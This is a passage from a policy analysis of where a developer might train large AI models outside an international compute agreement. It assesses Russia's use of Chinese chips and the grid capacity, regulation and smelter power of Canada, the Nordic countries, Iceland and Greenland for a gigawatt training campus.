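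An agreement that China signed would presumably end Chinese chip sales to Russia. If China stayed out, a developer could more easily train in China, close to the factories and their engineers, than ship scarce chips to Siberia. Chinese chips would therefore be most useful to a Russian haven if China signed the agreement but enforced it loosely.

### Doing it more slowly

A determined state might not need a gigawatt if it accepted older chips, longer runs and more electricity per calculation, and Russia has the electricity. The table assumes, as before, that chips deliver 35% of their rated speed. It covers two amounts of training compute, the 10^26 FLOP that would have trained most of 2026's Claude models and Nesov's guess for the next, larger one.

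| Cluster | H100-equivalents | IT power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 Dell shipments to Russia | 8,900 | 12 MW | 1 year | 15 years |
| 5% of Huawei's 2026 output | 44,000 | 110 MW | 11 weeks | 3 years |
| A copy of Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 6 weeks | 20 months |
| The reference load, filled with Ascend chips | 380,000 | 800 MW | 9 days | 4 months |

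The second row is the strongest evidence that a slower effort could work. A developer that already had the methods could train a model of 2026 quality in under three months, using a modest number of diverted Chinese chips on a site about the size of a large factory.

The usual objection to training slowly in a sanctioned country is that the host would fall further behind every year if rivals kept building. Epoch AI found that single-site computing capacity doubled every seven months. At that rate, if a developer took a year over a run that a leader finished in three months, the largest site's capacity would more than double in the extra nine months. Huawei's chips would not let the host catch up, since Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

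That reply holds only if the leaders keep going. If an agreement made them stop, the target would stay fixed while better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach it. A copy of Horinger could match the largest run in the table in under two years. Russia could power one without building anything new, and its 113,000 chips would be about 8% of what Huawei makes in a year. An agreement would have to track shipments of that size, because a rule that covered only gigawatt campuses would miss them.

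## Cold-climate countries: Canada, the Nordic states, Iceland and Greenland

Canada and the Nordic countries have cold air, big rivers and governments that lenders trust. They can also buy advanced chips freely, while sanctions keep most of those chips out of Russia and Iran. In an October 2026 study of where to put data centers, Qu and colleagues place nearly three quarters of the world's relocated capacity in Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland if demand grows slowly.

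### How the siting study works

Qu and colleagues asked where companies should build data centers that their home grids can't connect in time:

1. They mapped 12,445 existing data center clusters and projected growth to 2030 under four IEA scenarios, from slow ("Headwinds") to fast ("Lift-Off").
2. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, both for a data center on the public grid and for one with its own power plant. The costs leave out servers and chips.
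3. They combined these costs with the power, gas and fiber networks of 149 countries.
4. Their model placed the delayed capacity where total cost was lowest, keeping the signal delay under 100 milliseconds for work that needs quick answers.

If every country only expanded its own energy supply, 10% to 15% of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Relocation would bring more than 95% of that waiting capacity online. Canada takes 46.7% of the relocated capacity in the slow scenario and 29.3% in the fast one, where good sites become scarcer. Norway leads Europe with 17.8% in the slow scenario, followed by Sweden at 4.9% and Finland at 3.8%. The Arabian Peninsula comes next. In the fast scenario, the Nordic sites fill up and the Middle East takes more than 40% of the capacity that leaves Europe.

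The study measures costs in dollars per watt of IT power, so multiplying by 800 million gives the cost for the reference load.

| What raises the cost | Power source | Where it is highest | Added cost per watt | Added cost for the reference load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | public grid | Europe, North America | $1.06–1.38 | $0.8–1.1 billion |
| Water or land | public grid | North Africa, Latin America | under $0.52 | under $0.4 billion |
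| Fiber | public grid | West Asia, sub-Saharan Africa | up to $0.18 | up to $0.14 billion |
| Land | own plant | Europe | up to $1.81 | up to $1.4 billion |
| Water | own plant | West Asia | up to $1.50 | up to $1.2 billion |

None of these would deter a developer about to spend $18 billion on racks. Even the study's main saving, a fall in construction costs from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, is about $6.5 billion for a gigawatt campus.

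The study has four limits as a guide to havens:

- It sets no capacity limit on fiber. That matters little for training, which needs only a modest outside link.
- It excludes places where capital is expensive, including parts of North Africa, southern Latin America, West Asia and Eastern Europe. A haven developer might accept such a place.
- It minimizes cost across the world and doesn't test whether one site could get a gigawatt. It moves capacity out of France, for example, although France could easily host a campus.
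- It models the internal grids of only 24 countries. Canada isn't one of them, so the model treats the whole country as a single point, as if a dam in Labrador could supply Alberta.

The last limitation weakens the study's most striking result. The Norwegian figure is also a poor guide to how much power the Nordic grids can spare, because more than 60% of the new Nordic capacity in the model has its own power plants.

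### Canada

The reference load would use 1.4% of the roughly 620 TWh that Canada generates each year. But Canada's grids are provincial, and several have stronger links to the United States than to each other. The figures below are round numbers for 2024 and 2025.

| Province | Peak demand | Room for new loads | Limits on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec | 43,000 MW, winter | none at the peak | a minister must approve each new load of 5 MW or more |
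| Ontario | 25,000 MW, summer | little while crews rebuild old reactors | a 2025 law lets the government choose which data centers connect first |
| Alberta | 12,400 MW, winter | 1,200 MW until 2028 | the grid operator's cap on large loads |
| British Columbia | 11,400 MW, winter | short of energy in dry years | 300 MW for AI every two years |

Drought is the main risk in Québec and British Columbia, where dams supply nearly all the power. Canada's net exports to the United States fell from about 50 TWh in 2022 (nearly six reference loads) to under 20 TWh in 2024 (about two), mostly because of low rainfall, and British Columbia had to import power.

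Alberta burns gas instead. Its grid operator had requests for more than 16,000 MW when it capped large new connections in June 2025, and it then gave 907 MW to a single project, Greenlight, near Edmonton. Greenlight's owners plan to build a gas plant of about the same size there by 2030. A gigawatt campus would burn about 1% of Canada's gas output, most of which comes from Alberta. The province's grid is small enough that the campus would need a large battery and equipment that stays connected during faults.

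Canada's AI sites are still small. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) puts North America's AI data center capacity at 9.3 GW in 2024, 9.2 GW of it in the United States. IREN, a bitcoin mining company, has been converting three mines in British Columbia, with a combined 160 MW, to AI chips. The biggest plan, Wonder Valley in northern Alberta, would reach 7.5 GW on its own gas plants, but it began as an announcement by the investor Kevin O'Leary and had no large customer.

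Canada narrowly rates "feasible now". Alberta's grid operator judges that the existing system can carry 1,200 MW of new large loads by 2028, enough for the reference load if one site gets nearly all of it. The province would have to take that capacity back from the projects that hold it. Otherwise a developer would build a gas plant, which takes three to five years.

### The shared Nordic grid

Norway, Sweden, Finland and eastern Denmark share one synchronous grid with a combined winter peak of around 70,000 MW. Its operators already prepare for the failure of a 1,400 MW undersea cable exporting at full power. This affects power plants in the same way as a 1,400 MW load disconnecting, so the grid could survive the campus suddenly going offline.

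Supply is tighter. These figures are rough estimates from 2024 and 2025 data, with a 15% reserve. The dry-year row subtracts the hydropower each country might lose, about 30 TWh in Norway, 15 in Sweden and 4 in Finland.

| | Norway | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 41,000 MW | 53,000 MW | 24,000 MW |
| Firm capacity in winter | 28,000 MW | 25,500 MW | 12,000 MW |
| Peak demand | 25,000 MW | 25,500 MW | 15,000 MW |
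| Spare firm capacity | −800 MW | −4,000 MW | −5,000 MW |
| Net exports in 2024 | 18 TWh | 33 TWh | −3 TWh |
| Net exports in a dry year | −12 TWh | 18 TWh | −7 TWh |
| The same, with the reference load added | −21 TWh | 9 TWh | −16 TWh |

On the coldest evenings, none of the three has a full reserve of its own, so they rely on each other and on cables to the continent and Britain. Over a whole year, Norway and Sweden have surplus energy, but only Sweden would still have a surplus in a dry year.

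A gigawatt campus would be very large by Nordic standards. According to Argus Media, the Norwegian grid operator Statnett forecasts that data centers will use 9 TWh a year in Sweden, 7 TWh in Norway and about 4 TWh in Finland by 2030. The reference load would nearly equal the Swedish total.

### Norway

Norway has tightened its rules faster than any other country in the group. On November 9, the grid operator Statnett stopped taking new reservations of grid capacity from data centers until August 1, 2027 at the latest. Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) reports that the pause also covers pending applications to connect directly to the 420 kV grid, the kind of connection a gigawatt campus would need.

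Statnett's reason is that large data centers can change their power draw so quickly that the grid becomes harder to keep stable (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*). The Nordic grid naturally oscillates between Finland and the west at around 0.3 cycles per second, a frequency within the range of the power swings that training causes. A developer could smooth the swings with batteries, but Statnett would first have to accept the design.

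The queue is also far longer than the power supply:

- In November, data centers with a combined 800 MW had connections, another 4,200 MW had reservations and 9,100 MW was waiting, according to Teige.
- Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) reports inquiries for a further 18,000 MW. Together, the reservations, queue and inquiries exceed the highest demand Norway has ever recorded.
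- Projects that already have technical approval can still connect during the pause. The energy minister put these at up to 900 MW in total, less than one reference load.
- Only 6 of the 24 reservations due before August can go ahead as normal, according to Sævold (2026), in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*.

Most projects in the queue will probably never be built. The consultancy DNV expects about 12% of the projects that have asked for access to go ahead within ten years. It expects data centers across Norway to use 13 TWh a year by 2035, or about one and a half reference loads. DNV's *Norway's green energy industry sector stalling* forecast that the country would move into a power deficit around 2030 and import up to 5 TWh a year.

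In August, Norway's digitalization minister rejected a licensing scheme for data centers because she thought it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment (Tu.no, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, 2026). Less than three months later, the government announced that it planned one (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026), having concluded that there was too little power for everyone queuing for it (Tveitdal, *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, 2026). The law firm CMS warns data center operators that a new section of the Energy Act lets the authorities pass over their projects, usually without compensation.

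On December 3, five parties with a majority in parliament agreed to study charging a fee for large unused reservations and requiring data centers to build or pay for new generation or free up power elsewhere. Microsoft and the Norwegian developer Bulk Infrastructure told parliament that new generation could take so long to build that this requirement would in practice stop new data centers.

The largest sites show how far Norway is from a gigawatt today:

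| Site | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Skien | 240 MW | first stage due in 2026, for cloud storage |
| Nscale, Narvik | 230 MW, possibly 290 MW | under construction, due in 2027 |
| TikTok, Hamar | 90 MW, growing to 150 MW | running |
| Nscale, Bjerkreim | 360 MW | in the queue |
| Nscale, Hemnes | up to 1,000 MW | proposed |

The sizes come from Viseth's *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (2026), AlgorithmWatch's *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society*, and Teige. The data center company Nscale could build at Hemnes only if others dropped out of a full queue, according to Valle's *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (2026). Hemnes is in northern Norway, where Statnett had already stopped reserving power for large industrial users by May, according to Moja Norwegia's *What's Next for Electricity in Norway?* (2026).

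Viseth compares the Hemnes plan with Kvilldal, Norway's largest power plant, which is rated at 1,200 MW. The comparison understates the campus's energy needs, because Kvilldal produces only about 3.5 TWh in a normal year and the campus would use two and a half times that.

Gas is the more practical source. Norway produces about 120 billion cubic meters a year and exports nearly all of it. A campus beside one of the coastal gas terminals would burn under 2% of that output. Norway rates "feasible with dedicated power".

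### Sweden and Finland

Sweden has the strongest electricity supply of the three because it combines dams with six reactors and many wind farms. Most of its surplus is in the north, and the lines south are often full, so a northern campus would use power that is hard to deliver to other customers. The campus would still have to cut its load on the coldest evenings, when southern Sweden needs everything the lines can deliver.

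Sweden's largest announced AI site is at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm, where the Canadian investor Brookfield plans up to 750 MW. EcoDataCenter plans 240 MW at Borlänge, where it took over part of a closed paper mill that already had heavy power lines. A gigawatt developer would need a similar site to avoid waiting years for a new grid connection. Sweden rates "feasible now", provided the campus pauses during winter peaks in electricity demand.

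Finland is in a weaker position because it imports power in most winters. Its newest reactor, Olkiluoto 3, supplies about a tenth of peak demand, all of which is lost if the reactor fails. Its wind farms can produce very little during a cold, still week. A new line from Sweden added about 800 MW of import capacity in late 2025, but Sweden is short of power on the same evenings as Finland.

In Finland, Nebius, a Dutch-based AI cloud company, has been expanding its Mäntsälä site to 75 MW and has announced a 310 MW campus at Lappeenranta. According to Tu.no, Finland sets stricter requirements for data centers than Norway did in August.

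Finland produces no natural gas, and Russian pipeline deliveries ended in 2022. An on-site gas plant for the reference load would burn more gas than the whole country uses now, but the import terminal at Inkoo has enough spare capacity to supply it. Finland rates "feasible with dedicated power".

Denmark, which has the smallest grid of the mainland Nordic countries, has also stopped accepting new large connections. Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections* reports 60 GW of connection requests, including 14 GW from data centers.

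### Smelters as a source of power

Aluminum smelters already use the cold countries' largest reserve of firm power. A smelter passes a strong current through molten material in hundreds of steel tanks day and night, using about 14.5 MWh per tonne of metal.

| Country | Aluminum output (tonnes a year) | Average power | What it would take to free 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3.2 million | 5,300 MW | one smelter, Alouette in Québec |
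| Norway | 1.3 million | 2,150 MW | the two largest, Sunndal and Karmøy |
| Iceland | 850,000 | 1,400 MW | the two largest of three |
| Sweden | 130,000 | 215 MW | not possible |

A smelter and a campus can't take turns using the same power, because if the smelter's current stops for more than a few hours, the metal freezes in the pots and restarting takes months. A government would therefore have to choose between them.

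The developer could afford to buy out a smelter. If the smelter pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour under an old contract and the developer offers 10, the difference on 8.76 TWh is about $525 million a year, or more than $800 for each tonne of metal that Alouette would stop making. In many years that would be more than its owners' profit.

The campus could reuse the smelter's main lines and switchyard, but it would need new transformers because the smelter's feed direct current to the pots. In early 2026 the American company TeraWulf bought a closed smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, largely for its 480 MW of grid access. Closing a working smelter, by contrast, would eliminate a town's main employer and end contracts with customers abroad, and no government in these countries has proposed doing that for a data center.

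### Iceland

Iceland generates about 19.5 TWh a year from dams and geothermal steam, so the reference load would take 45% of it. The three smelters already use almost two thirds of the total. Iceland has no power cable to any other country, so it couldn't import the shortfall.

Iceland's state power company, Landsvirkjun, cut supplies to smelters and data centers in the winters of 2021–22 and 2023–24 because its reservoirs were low. Two new plants, the Hvammur dam and the Vaðalda wind farm, would add about 215 MW, but the wind farm would provide little firm power. Iceland could reach a gigawatt soon only by closing two aluminum smelters, Fjarðaál in the east and Grundartangi in the west, and using the roughly 1,100 MW they draw together. Fjarðaál's power contract runs into the 2040s, and aluminum is one of the country's main exports.

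In October 2025, a transformer failure at Grundartangi stopped about two thirds of its production. Its owner, Century Aluminum, expected to wait most of a year for replacement transformers. A developer who took over the site could face the same wait.

Losing a single 1,000 MW load could black out Iceland's grid, which has a peak of about 2,400 MW. The country has run smelters of over 500 MW for years with special protection, so a campus split between two smelter sites would be more realistic. Fiber between the sites could let them work together on one training run.

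Undersea cable systems connect Iceland to Scotland (FARICE-1), Denmark (DANICE), Ireland (IRIS) and Canada (Greenland Connect). Their separate landing points make a total cutoff unlikely. Cold outside air would provide nearly all of a cluster's cooling.

Iceland's data centers together draw somewhat over 100 MW, and bitcoin miners have used much of that. A developer might get 100 to 300 MW by combining power from the new plants with the miners' share, so Iceland rates "feasible only below a gigawatt".

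### Greenland

Greenland has about 57,000 people and no national grid. Each town has its own small power system, and no roads connect the towns. Five hydropower plants have a combined capacity of about 90 MW, and the largest, which supplies the capital, Nuuk, has 45 MW. The reference load would use about 15 times as much electricity as the whole territory.

American promoters nonetheless announced a campus at Kangerlussuaq in January 2026. It would start with 300 MW in 2027 and reach 1.5 GW by the end of 2028.

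| | What the plan needs | What Greenland has |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,500 MW | about 90 MW of hydropower, spread over five separate grids |
| Port | berths for heavy equipment and fuel, all year | a shallow harbor at the head of a fjord that freezes in winter |
| Fiber | two or more separate routes | one cable system along the west coast, with links to Canada and Iceland |
| Workers | 5,000 or more | about 500 residents at the site |

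Kangerlussuaq's only major advantage is a former American air base with a runway long enough for cargo planes, which could bring in the racks. The power equipment would have to come by ship during the ice-free months, and large ships can't dock at the harbor.

Greenland's rivers could eventually supply much of a campus's electricity. From about 2007 the American company Alcoa studied building an aluminum smelter near Maniitsoq with at least 600 MW of new hydropower, but it never built the dams or the smelter. Importing gas would be quicker than building dams, but it would require a terminal, storage tanks and a power plant at a site with no industrial base and short summers for outdoor work. Building at an ice-free port such as Nuuk would be easier, but the work would still be very unlikely to finish within five years.

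Oil and gas exploration may bring some of the missing infrastructure, though not soon. Robert Price, whose company is exploring the Jameson Land basin in eastern Greenland, told Trapnell in *Greenland Could Become New Frontier for Oil and Data Centers* that he expects infrastructure to follow discoveries. He said Greenland lacks the infrastructure that mining and oil projects would need, even with three new international airports. Greenland's rating is "notional".

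### Able hosts, but unlikely havens

Canada and Sweden, the two strongest candidates here, belong to NATO, as do Norway, Finland, Iceland and Denmark. Denmark handles Greenland's defense and most of its foreign policy. The agreement Finke imagines would cover China and the members of NATO, so it would include all of these countries.

Their governments also have much of what they would need to enforce a limit. In Québec, loads as small as 5 megawatts, 1/200 of a gigawatt campus, already need the minister's approval, and British Columbia rations power for AI. If Norway adopts its proposed licensing scheme, its licences could include a condition on training. Any of these governments could refuse to sign an agreement or later withdraw from it, but to host a cluster it would then have to give a foreign developer a gigawatt that its own industry is already waiting for.
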